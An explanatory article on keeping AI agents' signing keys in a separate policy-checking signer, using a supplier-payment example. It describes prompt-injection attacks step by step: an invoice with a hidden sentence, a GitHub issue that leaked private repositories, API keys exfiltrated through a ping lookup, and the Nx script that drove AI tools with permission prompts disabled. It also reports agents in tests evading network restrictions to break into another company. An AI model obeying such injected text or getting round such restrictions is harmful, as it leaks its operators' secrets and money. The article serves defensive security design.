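# Trusted signers and untrusted AI agents: the security boundary and the custody of keys

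## What are the trusted signer, the untrusted agent and the boundary between them?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to act on someone's behalf. It reads messages and files, calls other software and works through a task in several steps without a person directing each one. Tasks such as publishing a software package, committing code under a developer's name, certifying a contract or ordering a bank transfer can require a digital signature, which is made with a private key. A trusted signer is a small, separate component that holds the private key so that the agent does not have to. The agent sends the signer a request, and the signer checks it against a set of explicit rules, called the policy, and returns a signature or a refusal. Requests and signatures cross the boundary between the two, but the key always stays inside the signer.

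Most of the ideas behind this arrangement date from the 1970s and 1980s, when the concern was several people sharing one mainframe. Researchers have only recently applied them to AI agents, and the designs are at different stages. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, describes a background program that holds keys for agents and states that no full implementation exists yet. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, built a prototype around hardware key storage and ran attacks against it.

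### Paying suppliers through a signer

Take a small company whose agent pays its suppliers. Invoices arrive by email. The agent reads each one, matches it with an order and writes a payment instruction: the payee's account number, the amount, a reference. The bank ignores instructions without a valid signature, so the agent passes this one to the signer, whose policy has three rules. The account must be on a list of approved payees, no payment may exceed €500, and the payments of one day may not exceed €2,000 in total. For a payee p, an amount a, the approved list P and the total T already signed that day, the signer signs only if

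p ∈ P, 0 < a ≤ 500 and T + a ≤ 2,000.

Suppose the signer has signed €1,700 by mid-afternoon. A request for €300 to an approved account passes and a request for €301 fails, although both are well under the limit for a single payment. An invoice for €620 fails at any hour, and somebody at the company has to pay it another way. (Or the agent splits it into two payments of €310, and the signer, early enough in the day, signs both. The policy contains no rule against splitting. The daily limit still caps the cost of such a trick, at €2,000 and only to accounts on the list.)

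The *operator* is the company, which set the policy and is accountable for what the agent does. The *relying party* is the bank, which receives the signature and acts on it.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature depends on a matching pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key; nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one. Signing produces a signature from the private key and a message. Verifying uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the message. If someone changes even one digit of an account number in the message after signing, the check fails.

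The standard definition of security for signatures lets an attacker obtain valid signatures on as many messages of its choice as it likes. The scheme counts as secure only if the attacker still cannot produce a signature on any other message. An agent that requests signatures from a signer is in much the same position, so if the scheme is secure, even ten thousand signatures would not help it forge another. But the definition gives no protection for the messages that the signer did sign.

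None of the three inputs to verification records who asked for the signature or why. If an intruder gets the signer to sign a transfer, the bank's check gives the same result as it would for a transfer the company wanted. So anyone who can get a message signed can act as the key's owner for that message, without seeing the key. But the intruder has no copy of the key, and can make no new signatures once the company cuts off access to the signer. A stolen key would keep working until every relying party stopped accepting it.

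Unlike a signing key, a password, access token or API key is a *bearer secret*, which works for anyone who has a copy. As Ganesan points out, the copy works from any machine and for anything the secret permits. A program normally has to send a bearer secret to use it, so the secret passes through the program's memory and often ends up in configuration files too. With a signing key, the program sends only the signature. The relying party can also send a fresh random number, called a challenge, and require a signature over it, so that an eavesdropper who records one answer cannot reuse it. Passkeys, which many people now use instead of passwords, work this way, but each use requires a human gesture, which an agent working alone cannot supply.

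Agents still authenticate largely with bearer secrets. Many of them use external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which a server lists the tools it offers and an agent calls them with structured arguments. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for delegating limited access. OAuth also issues bearer tokens by default, but an extension called DPoP can tie a token to a key, so a thief needs both.

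A signing key is better than a password only if it is stored where the agent cannot read it, because a key the agent can read is as easy to copy as a password. Sambrook and Sovio report that agents that sign usually keep the private key in a plain file, an environment variable or a container's memory, where any process within the agent's reach can read it.

### Drawing the line around the agent

Here, *agent* means the AI model, the software that runs it and every process it starts, all of which are untrusted. Published designs differ on where the boundary lies. Ganesan also treats the model-driven process and everything it starts as untrusted, but separates them from the runtime, the program that launches the agent and owns its network connections, and relies on the runtime to report which service the agent is talking to. By contrast, *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system that runs agents inside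 small virtual machines, treats even its own helper program inside the virtual machine as untrusted.

These differences matter because they determine what must still work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. Those parts make up the *trusted computing base*. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee depends on a component, which may still be full of bugs. For example, if Ganesan's runtime reports the wrong service, the guarantee about which service a signature is valid for fails. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, counts the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the component that enforces it as the trusted base, and excludes the model.

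For the supplier company, the trusted parts include the signer's code, the place where the key is kept and the systems beneath them. They also include the list of payees, the clock and the running total T, because an agent that could reset T to zero would have no daily limit. The model has to stay outside the boundary because an attacker can exploit even rare mistakes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) notes that a checker that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still leaves an attacker the other 1%.

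### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) treats the main threat as a user with a legitimate account and bad intentions, who can write and run any program. An AI agent that has gone wrong is in much the same position. The study favours a *reference monitor*, a checker placed between every program and everything the program might use. The monitor compares each attempt with a table of permissions. The table's rows are users and programs, its columns are files, devices and other programs, and its entries are the operations allowed.

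Anderson set three requirements for such a mechanism:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must run on every access, with no exceptions.
3. It must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

The study then measured GCOS III, an operating system on a Honeywell machine, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while working on a user's behalf. If the operating system itself counted as the checker, then the checker was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, and nobody could analyse it completely.

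A signer that meets the requirements is a reference monitor for one kind of operation. Tamper-proof means that the agent cannot edit the payee list, replace the signer's program or reset the total. The signer must also run on every access, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. If the company leaves a copy of the key in a backup folder that the agent can read, the agent can sign payments itself and bypass the three payment rules. The agent may also be able to bypass them if the bank accepts a password instead of the signature. *AESP* (2026), a payment design for agents, acknowledges that a compromised agent bypasses its policy entirely if the agent's process can call the signing functions directly.

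The trusted signer should be small because testing alone shows little about whether it is secure. The panel wrote that if hired attackers fail to break into a system, its security is still unknown. Three rules about payments fit on a page, and a careful reader can check the code that applies them, but the software around a modern agent is too large to check this way.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

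Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* collected eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which shape almost every proposal for agents that sign.

*Least privilege* means that every program and every user has only the permissions the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage when something goes wrong. The supplier agent can only request payments of up to €500 to known accounts. Its job does not require taking out loans or signing leases, so it cannot use the company's key for either.

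*Complete mediation* means checking authority at every access to every object. This is the same as Anderson's second requirement, but Saltzer and Schroeder spelled out what it implies. The checks must cover start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They were also suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. For example, if a signer approves a payee on Monday and stores the result, and the company removes that payee from its list on Tuesday, the signer will still pay the account on Wednesday.

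Another of the eight principles explains why the policy lists approved payees rather than banned ones. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in one that forbids things tends to let something through, and nobody may notice. The two men offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a second look.

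Their paper also gives an early description of the signer, under the name *protected subsystem*. This is a collection of programs and data in which only those programs can access the data, and anything outside can only call the programs at fixed entry points. The paper's examples are a file that people can open only on weekdays between nine and four, and a file that changes only if two users agree. A signer that limits a key to signing at most €2,000 a day is also a protected subsystem.

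### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An attacker can go after a company's money without stealing the key, by sending an invoice with a hidden sentence, perhaps in white text on a white background. The sentence says that the supplier has changed banks and that payment should go to a new account. A human clerk would never see it, but the agent reads the whole file and may follow it. This is called *prompt injection*. The attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent carries them out as though they came from the operator. Content other than documents can also carry these instructions. *Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on agent payments, describes attacks that drain a wallet through the manipulated output of a tool that the agent calls.

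Christodorescu and colleagues treat prompt injection as the bad side of an ability that people want. An agent that correctly uses a tool after reading its documentation has also taken instructions from a text it came across. They distinguish prompt injection from this ordinary instruction-following by where the instruction came from and how much it changes the task, both of which are hard to establish from inside the model.

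The attacker gains a "confused deputy", a term from Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. The article tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed it and the billing information was lost.

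None of the obvious fixes worked well. The compiler could refuse that one file name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and the staff would have had to change the compiler each time they added another. It could refuse every file in the directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence, with no way to express which one it was using for a given write. His remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable token that both names a thing and carries permission to use it. The user would hand over a token for the output file, but could not hand over one for the billing records because the user never had it.

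A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority for another's purpose. The supplier agent becomes one as soon as it obeys the hidden sentence, because it uses the access the company gave it to serve whoever wrote the invoice. The signer can become one too, which is the central problem that Sambrook and Sovio address. In their account, moving the key into hardware stops the agent from reading it, but an attacker can still try to get the agent to use it. The hardware has full authority to sign and cannot distinguish a request that reflects the operator's wishes from one that came out of an email. In payment systems, the result is a valid signature on an order the operator did not want. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of attacks on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, describes this as intact execution and compromised decision-making.

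In the example, the payee list blocks payment to the new account, but it does not block an injected request to pay €480 to a listed supplier who is owed nothing.

### The boundary and the hardware

The boundary divides authority so that the agent may propose a payment, only the signer may sign it, and only the operator may change the rules. Systems implement this division in different ways. In *Tracekit Box*, the signer runs on the same host as the virtual machine and accepts requests only through a Unix socket (a local channel between programs) that the agent cannot reach. *aiAuthZ* (2026) keeps the policy, the keys and other secrets on a separate machine and treats the agent's whole machine as untrusted. Sambrook and Sovio put the key in a hardware keystore, a device that signs internally, and place software checks in front of it.

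One of these materials, the *trusted execution environment* (TEE), is often confused with the boundary itself. A TEE is an area protected by the processor. Pei, Tschofenig and colleagues, in *Trusted Execution Environment Provisioning (TEEP) Architecture*, define it as an environment where only authorised code runs and no outside code can read or tamper with the data. They add that the level of security varies between products. A TEE is a good place for a signer, and they list keeping keys behind a narrow interface among its uses.

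But a TEE does not create the boundary by itself. Suppose the supplier company puts the entire agent into one, model and key together. The TEE keeps out the cloud provider's administrators and any other customer on the same hardware. The invoice with the hidden sentence still gets in, because the agent's job is to read invoices, and the model that reads it is inside the TEE with the key. A signer that runs as an ordinary program under a separate user account does separate the authority to sign from the agent, without special hardware, but it is vulnerable to anyone who gains administrator rights on the machine.

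Ganesan defines four assurance levels for protecting the keys. AL0 keeps them in software, AL1 uses a keystore provided by the platform without hardware isolation, AL2 uses dedicated security hardware such as a TPM chip, and AL3 uses a TEE that also isolates the agent's code. The protocol and the roles of signer and agent are the same at every level. Even at AL3, the component that holds the keys is separate from the model's process, and the model can request a signature but cannot create one.

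## Why is the agent treated as untrusted?

An operating system applies the same checks to every ordinary program. A text editor and a virus must both go through the kernel, the core of the system, to open a file, and nobody has to work out first which one is harmless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026, with later revisions) argues that the software around an AI model should treat the model the same way. The model may propose any action, but rules outside it determine which ones go ahead, and those rules must hold however badly the model behaves.

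The signer applies the same rules whatever the reason for the agent's bad behaviour. Suppose the supplier company's agent requests a payment to an account that is not on the approved list. An attacker may have hidden the account number in an invoice, or the model may have copied a number from the wrong line. Its training may also have given it a goal the company never intended, such as clearing the inbox by any means, which is quickest if it pays everyone who writes. The signer refuses the request in each case, and the company can look for the cause afterwards. The paper therefore makes no assumption about whether a model is sound, contains a hidden backdoor or has learned to game its objectives.

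Agents have also caused harm without any attacker involved. In 2026, OpenAI ran internal tests with some of the models' safeguards switched off. Agents pursuing their assigned tasks got around their network restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper attributes the break-in to incomplete barriers, but some critics conclude that capable agents will defeat any barrier.

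If the model may be hostile, the signer has to expect attacks on itself as well as improper requests. Just as a kernel must safely handle any call from a malicious program, the signer must safely handle a negative amount, a payee name a million characters long, or a request that arrives halfway through another.

A further reason to distrust language models in particular is that they cannot reliably keep instructions apart from data. Conventional systems have ways to do this. For example, hardware can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, which makes it much harder for an attacker to send in data and have the machine run it as a program. A language model receives the company's request and the supplier's invoice as a single stream of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers can put markers around the invoice and train the model to ignore any instructions between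 them, but this is learned behavior, and attackers have repeatedly found wording that overcomes it.

### Eleven attacks on agents

The paper supports its position with eleven attacks on agents that security researchers described in 2024 and 2025, and matches each attack with the design principles it violated. Three of the five principles date from the 1970s: least privilege, complete mediation and tamper resistance. The fourth, secure information flow, means that secrets do not reach unauthorized places, even through a series of steps that are each permitted. The fifth, which the paper calls the "human weak link", is that a design has to account for people who misconfigure systems or approve warnings without understanding them.

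| Product | What the attacker got the system to do | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Find private data, such as emails, and hide it in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin, a coding agent (exposed ports) | Serve its whole file system on the public internet | Least privilege, information flow |
| ChatGPT's memory feature | Store an instruction that sent later conversations to the attacker | Tamper resistance, information flow |
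| Amp, a coding agent | Edit its own settings to allow new commands | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek's chat service | Run a script in the user's browser that stole the login token | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Command-line tools built on language models | Print control codes that the user's terminal then executed | Complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator, a browsing agent | Copy personal data from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Information flow, human weak link |
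| Devin (secrets) | Send passwords and keys from its environment to the attacker | Least privilege, information flow |
| Cursor, a code editor | Leak secrets and cloud credentials after reading a support ticket | Least privilege, information flow |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | Read API keys from a file and send them out through a network command | Least privilege, information flow |
| Computer-use agents ("AI ClickFix") | Paste a malicious command from a web page into a terminal | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

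All eleven attacks violated secure information flow, and six violated least privilege. Three violated complete mediation, two violated tamper resistance, and two violated the human weak link principle. These totals are approximate because the paper's table and its case descriptions disagree in three places. For example, the description of the Cursor attack lists four principles, but the table lists only two.

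The Claude Code attack shows how a sensible safeguard can fail. Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, required a person to approve many of the commands that could send data to unknown places, but `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable, ran without approval. The attacker hid a prompt in a code file, telling the agent to read the API keys in a nearby file and then ping an address that contained those keys. A computer has to look up a named address before it can ping it, and the lookup carried the keys to a server the attacker controlled.

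Four of the eleven attacks exposed credentials (those on DeepSeek, Cursor and Claude Code, and the one on Devin's secrets). If these credentials had been signing keys held inside a signer, the agent could not have read them. But many were bearer secrets, which a signer can replace only where the service accepts signatures. Most of the other attacks targeted emails, conversations or control of the machine, which moving keys to a signer does not protect.

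The eleven cases are limited evidence. Ten of them come from one researcher's blog, Embrace the Red, which is also among the affiliations listed on the paper. Researchers published these attacks because they worked, so the cases cannot show how often attacks fail. The paper argues that the principles could have prevented the attacks, but it reports no tests on rebuilt products. It also says that some of the remedies, such as tracking where information goes after it passes through a model, are still open research problems.

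### Would a robust model be enough?

Many developers would rather fix the model. They train it to ignore injected instructions and add learned filters, which are other models that inspect its inputs and outputs. If these defences work well enough, a separate signer with its own rules may not justify the engineering effort it takes, the delays it adds and the legitimate work it sometimes blocks. The paper acknowledges these drawbacks and accepts that such defences can substantially reduce successful attacks. As evidence, it cites a set of filters that Anthropic described in January 2026. Those filters protect against jailbreaks, in which users coax forbidden answers out of a model, so they are only indirect evidence about instructions hidden in an invoice.

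There is some direct evidence that models resist hostile instructions. Sambrook and Sovio tested four models on signing tasks with hostile instructions planted in what the models read. Without protection, three of the four followed such instructions, and attacks on those three succeeded in 18.1% of 144 trials. In a real theft in August 2025, attackers' software tried to use AI tools on victims' computers to look for secrets. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) found that the software targeted such tools on 366 systems, and only 95 of these (about 26%) produced the file the attackers wanted. Many of the tools appear to have refused, and some explained that the request looked like credential theft.

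Models have also become less likely to expose secrets when nobody is attacking them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that public code written with Claude Code contained 31 secrets per 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) in August 2025 and 13 in December, about the same rate as for people working without the tool. The fall coincided with the release of a new model, but changes in how people used the tool may also have contributed.

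So robustness is real and has improved. Whether it is enough depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a thousand, an attacker who sends a thousand invoices has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If p is one in ten thousand, the chance is still about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure will raise these figures, and a company that blocks suspicious senders will lower them. The paper cites studies from 2025 in which attackers got past defences by tailoring their methods to them. Newer models may hold out longer, but these results are a reason not to treat a low average success rate as a limit on what a determined attacker can do.

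The paper makes two further replies that would apply even to a much better model. One is that instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous. Suppose the company tells its agent to "pay whatever is outstanding this week", and a regular supplier writes to say that it has changed banks. Even a model that could not be tricked would have to guess whether the instruction covers the new account. The signer only checks whether the account is on the list. Someone still has to write the list, and the paper admits that checking whether a policy captures what people meant is an unsolved problem, but a person can at least read an explicit policy and correct it.

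The other reply is that a model's behaviour varies. The same request can produce different actions on different runs, and even a model set up to give identical answers to identical inputs can behave differently after an attacker changes a few words. Behaviour also changes between versions. Claude Code's leak rate more than halved in four months under the same product name, and a future update could just as well raise it. A company that tested last month's model knows little about this month's, whereas the rule T + a ≤ 2,000 gives the same result whichever model sends the request.

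Using a second model as the guard does not remove these difficulties, because researchers have built attacks that defeat the main model and the guard together. Sambrook and Sovio's design includes a model that checks whether a signing request matches what the user asked for. When the agent tried to sign `contract_v2_final_approved.txt` instead of the expected `contract.txt`, that model approved the request in all 60 trials.

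Robustness is still useful. The paper favours combining models that plan and interpret with fixed rules that control what they can do. For the supplier company, a better model would also help in cases the policy doesn't cover, such as the €480 payment to a listed supplier who is owed nothing. Unless a person is checking, only the model's judgement might stop that payment.

### When credentials are within reach

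Reports of AI-agent incidents often mix two kinds of event. An attacker may manipulate an agent into doing damage, or a thief may steal credentials from a machine that happens to have an agent on it. Both are reasons to keep keys out of reach, but only manipulation is evidence about how models behave.

In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) described a now well-known way to manipulate agents that use GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. GitHub provides an MCP server through which an agent can work in a user's account. In the demonstration, a user had one public and one private repository (a project's collection of files). An attacker posted an issue, normally a bug report or a suggestion, in the public one. According to Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the issue praised the project, complained that its author deserved more recognition and asked the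 reader to go through all the author's repositories to put that right. The agent read the issue, collected private information and, as Ganesan recounts, published it in a public pull request (a proposed change to the code).

The agent caused the leak, which was part of a test by researchers. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the attack used no bug in GitHub's software. The attacker also did not need to see a credential. The agent's token covered every repository the user could reach, and the agent used it on the attacker's behalf, which makes the agent a confused deputy. A signer with equally broad rules would have approved the same steps. The researchers told DevClass that developers could avoid the problem by checking each action, but suspected that many users choose "always allow".

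Ganesan also lists attacks in which agents gave away the credentials themselves. In a 2026 attack called Comment and Control, a crafted pull-request title hijacked several coding agents on automated build systems, and the agents leaked the repository's secrets through the site that hosted the code. In others, attackers extracted tokens using only the name of a branch (a parallel version of the code), or switched off the agent's warnings with a settings file in the repository. Ganesan attributes the latter attacks to safeguards that ran inside the agent, where hostile content could disable them.

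#### The Nx theft

The largest of these thefts began without an AI agent, through an attack on Nx, a software build tool installed about six million times a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) is the project's own account of the attack on 26 August 2025. An attacker opened a pull request with shell commands in its title, and an automated check on GitHub ran them. The commands obtained a GitHub token with permission to change the repository. The attacker used it to start the project's publishing process with a malicious script in place of the real one, and the script stole the token for npm, the public registry where Nx publishes its packages. The attacker then used the npm token to publish infected versions of Nx, which stayed available for four hours.

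Anyone who installed one of them also ran a script that searched the computer for credentials and uploaded them to a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets, about half of them still valid when it checked. The usual figure of 1,079 compromised machines is less certain. GitGuardian uses it in its summary, but in its detailed account 1,079 is the number of repositories with at least one secret. If some machines uploaded more than once, fewer machines were compromised.

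AI tools played a supporting part in the theft. The script ran whichever of Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q it found, with options that switch off the tools' requests for permission, and prompted them to list sensitive files. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports that this worked in "hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with GitGuardian's count of 95. Whichever count is right, the script also extracted GitHub and npm tokens directly with ordinary commands, so the theft would have happened without the AI tools, though it might have turned up fewer files.

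On 28 August an attacker began using the stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 5,500 such repositories. GitGuardian counted 10,767, containing 82,901 further secrets.

The Nx project's normal publishing process attaches a signed statement of where a package was built. The infected packages had no signed statement, which is how the Nx team could tell that they had not come from its system. But npm did not require one, so a stolen bearer token was enough to publish packages without it, and people could install them. The project has since stopped using npm tokens. The registry now checks the identity of the build system instead, and a person has to approve each release.

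#### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source personal assistant that became very popular in January 2026. Sambrook and Sovio quote its security policy as describing the agent as "not a trusted principal", and write that the software lost private keys to an email injection in under five minutes. This appears to be the demonstration described in Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched*, in which Matvey Kukuy, the head of Archestra.AI, extracted a private key from a computer running OpenClaw by sending it an email.

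Other OpenClaw credentials leaked because some workspaces, the folders where the assistant keeps its memory and files, ended up public. GitGuardian's *Moltbot personal assistant goes viral and so do your secrets* (2026) explains that the workspace is designed as a code repository so that users can back it up online, and that the documentation recommends a private one. GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in the public workspaces, including one that opened a healthcare company's entire internal documentation and others that gave full access to a financial start-up's servers. Nobody had to deceive a model to cause these leaks. Tenable's *Agentic AI Security* adds that the software stored API keys as plain text, so anyone who could read the files could use the keys.

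Moltbook, a website where such agents post messages, leaked credentials too. According to Okta's *Agents run amok*, the site's developers left a database key in code that any visitor could view in a browser. The database held registered agents' API keys, which anyone could use to post as those agents. No agent contributed to this mistake, but signing keys would still have limited the harm. A site that verifies signatures needs to store only public keys, which a thief cannot use to impersonate anyone.

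### What surveys of exposed credentials can show

Several security companies have tried to measure how common the conditions for such incidents are. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (April 2025) found that most MCP servers receive their credentials through command-line arguments or environment variables, which often come from a configuration file. Even the official servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database did this.

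The survey of 5,205 MCP servers that Ganesan cites is *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), which the security company Astrix published on 15 October 2025. Astrix searched GitHub for MCP servers, downloaded each project's introductory page and had a language model classify the server's credentials from that page. About 88% of the servers required credentials, with 53% using static keys or tokens, 8.5% using OAuth and 26.4% using a method the model could not classify. Even if the model's other classifications are correct, the share using static keys or tokens could be anywhere from 53% to about 79%, because the unclassified servers may use them too.

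The number of servers is also uncertain. Skverer writes that about 30% of the downloaded repositories were not real MCP servers, so the percentages may describe around 3,600 servers rather than 5,205. The sample also favours popular projects. More importantly, the survey covered the instructions on project pages. It did not count installations or examine how companies store their keys, and a server that needs a static key has not necessarily leaked one. In the same post, Astrix released a tool for handling such keys, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

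GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reported in March 2026 that it had found 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub during 2025. It confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, still worked when it detected them. The most common working secrets were Google API keys, followed by login details for Postgres databases. GitGuardian partly blames the setup guides for popular MCP servers, which show users how to put a key directly in the file.

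GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, so the 24,008 in MCP files amount to less than a tenth of one percent. Private code is probably worse, since the company found secrets in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, against 5.6% of the public ones. It also found that more than 64% of the secrets that worked in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

A count of leaked secrets does not show who leaked them, because a key looks the same in a file whether a developer pasted it there or an agent wrote it. The count also does not show whether anyone used the keys, and it treats a key that allows a few web searches the same as one that opens a company's customer database.

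The 8.8% is also a poor guide to signing keys. GitGuardian tests many secrets by trying them on the service that issued them. A private key often doesn't show where it is valid, so it may be impossible to test, and an untestable key isn't counted as working even if it could still sign a payment. In a separate study with Google, GitGuardian compared a million leaked private keys with public records of the certificates that identify websites. Only 4.5% matched a trusted certificate. About half of the matching keys belonged to a certificate that was still valid at the time of the leak, so anyone who found such a key could have impersonated the website.

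## How does a request to sign cross the boundary?

Moving the supplier company's key into a signer stops the agent from leaking it, but the signer still has to decide, request by request, what to sign. Published designs differ in the details. Together they suggest the following steps:

1. The agent sends a structured request with a payee's account number, an amount, an invoice reference and a request number.
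2. The signer identifies the process and the session that sent the request.
3. The signer builds the payment instruction from these fields, or decodes an instruction the agent has written, so that it knows exactly which bytes it would sign.
4. The signer checks the payee, the amount, the remaining budget, the expiry time and the request number.
5. If a check fails, the signer refuses or escalates, which means holding the request until a person decides.
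6. If every check passes, the signer reserves the amount in the budget and then signs.
7. The signer adds the request and its outcome to a log and releases the signature.

### Identifying the caller

Ganesan's proposed authenticator signs only for processes it launched. It identifies them by tracing each caller back through the processes that started it. Most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process requested a signature, so the check is ordinary software that an administrator can defeat.

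Sambrook and Sovio rely on sessions instead. The operator registers the agent in advance, and the agent uses a one-time key to open a session for each turn of a conversation. The agent receives an encrypted token containing its identity, the operations it may request, the number of signatures it may obtain, an expiry time and the user's original instruction, word for word. In their tests, a session allowed 15 signatures and lasted 300 seconds.

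Neither method shows whose instructions the agent is following. A supplier agent that has just followed an instruction hidden in an invoice is still the registered process in a valid session, and a malicious script that it starts has the right process ancestry. Identification still keeps other programs out and lets the signer determine which policy and budget to apply.

### Reading the exact bytes

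A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a message of any length into 32 bytes, from which nobody can feasibly recover the message. Signature schemes usually hash a message and sign the result, so many key services accept the hash alone. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, give example code for a customer-support agent that issues refunds. The agent's code writes out the refund, hashes it and sends the hash to Google's key service, which signs it in hardware. The service receives only the 32 bytes, so it cannot distinguish a refund of $149 from one of $10,000. Saboo and Dong therefore put the refund limit in a separate gateway.

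The signer needs the message itself so that it can compute the hash. If the agent sent only a hash and a description, it could describe a payment of €40 and send the hash of a payment of €9,000. In *AESP*, the signer parses the message, applies the policy to the values in it and ignores any values the agent declared. It never signs a bare hash, and it sends any message it cannot parse to a person.

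Decoding also catches honest mistakes. *SoK* (2026), a security survey of agents that trade and pay, notes that an agent can reason correctly about a payment and still encode it wrongly, for example by confusing units. Some digital currencies use millionths of a unit and others use steps a trillion times smaller, so confusing them can be expensive.

When the signer knows the message format, it is safer for the signer to build the message than to decode one from the agent. The supplier agent could send only a supplier's number, and the signer could look up the account in its own list. A hidden sentence then couldn't change the account number, because the request would have no field for one.

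### When the right fields still permit too much

Even a correctly decoded message can allow more than its fields suggest. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that pay with stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. In its example, a buyer allows an agent to pay a coffee merchant up to $25 by Friday. The agent asks the buyer's wallet to sign a "permit" that names the merchant, $25 and Friday, all of which match the buyer's instructions. But a permit gives the merchant an allowance to draw on, and Friday is only the deadline for submitting the permit. Once the permit is submitted, the allowance stays open past Friday, so anyone who steals the merchant's key next month can send the $25 to any address.

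This is roughly like the difference between a bank transfer, which pays once, and a direct debit, which lets someone else collect later.

You and colleagues therefore judge a signed object by every transfer that anyone holding it could cause. Suppose the buyer allows payments on network c₀ in currency a₀ to payees in the set Y, up to a total of κ, between times t₀ and t₁. The signer works out the network c, the currency a, the set R of possible recipients, the largest possible total A, and the earliest and latest times f and l at which money could move. It signs only if

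c = c₀, a = a₀, R ⊆ Y, A ≤ κ and t₀ ≤ f ≤ l ≤ t₁.

The coffee permit fails because R includes everybody and l has no limit.

The researchers tested this on 2,130 computer-generated objects, running attack programs against the code that would process each one. For 1,680 of them, at least one program moved money in a way the buyer had not allowed. Two common checks both accepted 265 of these 1,680. One check compares the displayed fields and expiry, and the other allows only approved addresses. Ninety of the 265 were permits or similar allowances. The others became valid too early, exceeded the limit by a tiny amount or authorised the same payment twice. The researchers chose how many objects of each type to generate, so 265 out of 1,680 is not an estimate of how often real wallets make this mistake.

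Simulating a payment before signing it also misses some of these cases, because a permit moves no money when the wallet signs it. A rule in *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) addresses this by refusing any set of transactions that leaves an untrusted party with an allowance. In the tests by You and colleagues, simulation accepted 840 of the 1,680 bad objects, and a check for leftover allowances reduced the number accepted to 630. Many of those 630 were valid for too long.

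### Taking the destination from the connection

When an agent logs in to a service, the signer must also identify the service that will receive the signature. Suppose a hidden sentence sends the supplier agent to a fake copy of the bank's website. The fake site contacts the real bank, receives a login challenge and passes it to the agent. If the signer relied on the model to identify the site, it would get the bank's name, because the page looks like the bank's. The fake site could then forward the signature to the bank and log in as the company.

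In Ganesan's design, the runtime reads the site's name from the live TLS connection, the encrypted link on which a server proves its name with a certificate. The signer includes that name in what it signs. It also keeps a separate key for each service, so it has no key for a fake bank site and refuses to sign. If the fake site did obtain a signature, the real bank would find another site's name in it and reject it. Passkeys rely on the browser for the same protection.

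A payment check can fail in a similar way if it gets its facts from the party being paid. x402, a protocol for paying web services automatically, uses a go-between that compares the signed payment with requirements the merchant wrote. You et al. tested a copy of this check on 780 bad payments. The copy accepted 120 when the requirements came from the buyer's limits and 690 when the merchant wrote them.

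### Four requests

Suppose the supplier company's signer has already signed €1,200 of payments today, out of the €2,000 limit. The agent then makes these requests:

| Request | Signed so far today | Result | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 41: €300 to a listed supplier | €1,200 | Signed | €1,500 |
| No. 42: €450 to an unknown account | €1,500 | Refused | €1,500 |
| No. 41 again: €300 to the same supplier | €1,500 | Refused | €1,500 |
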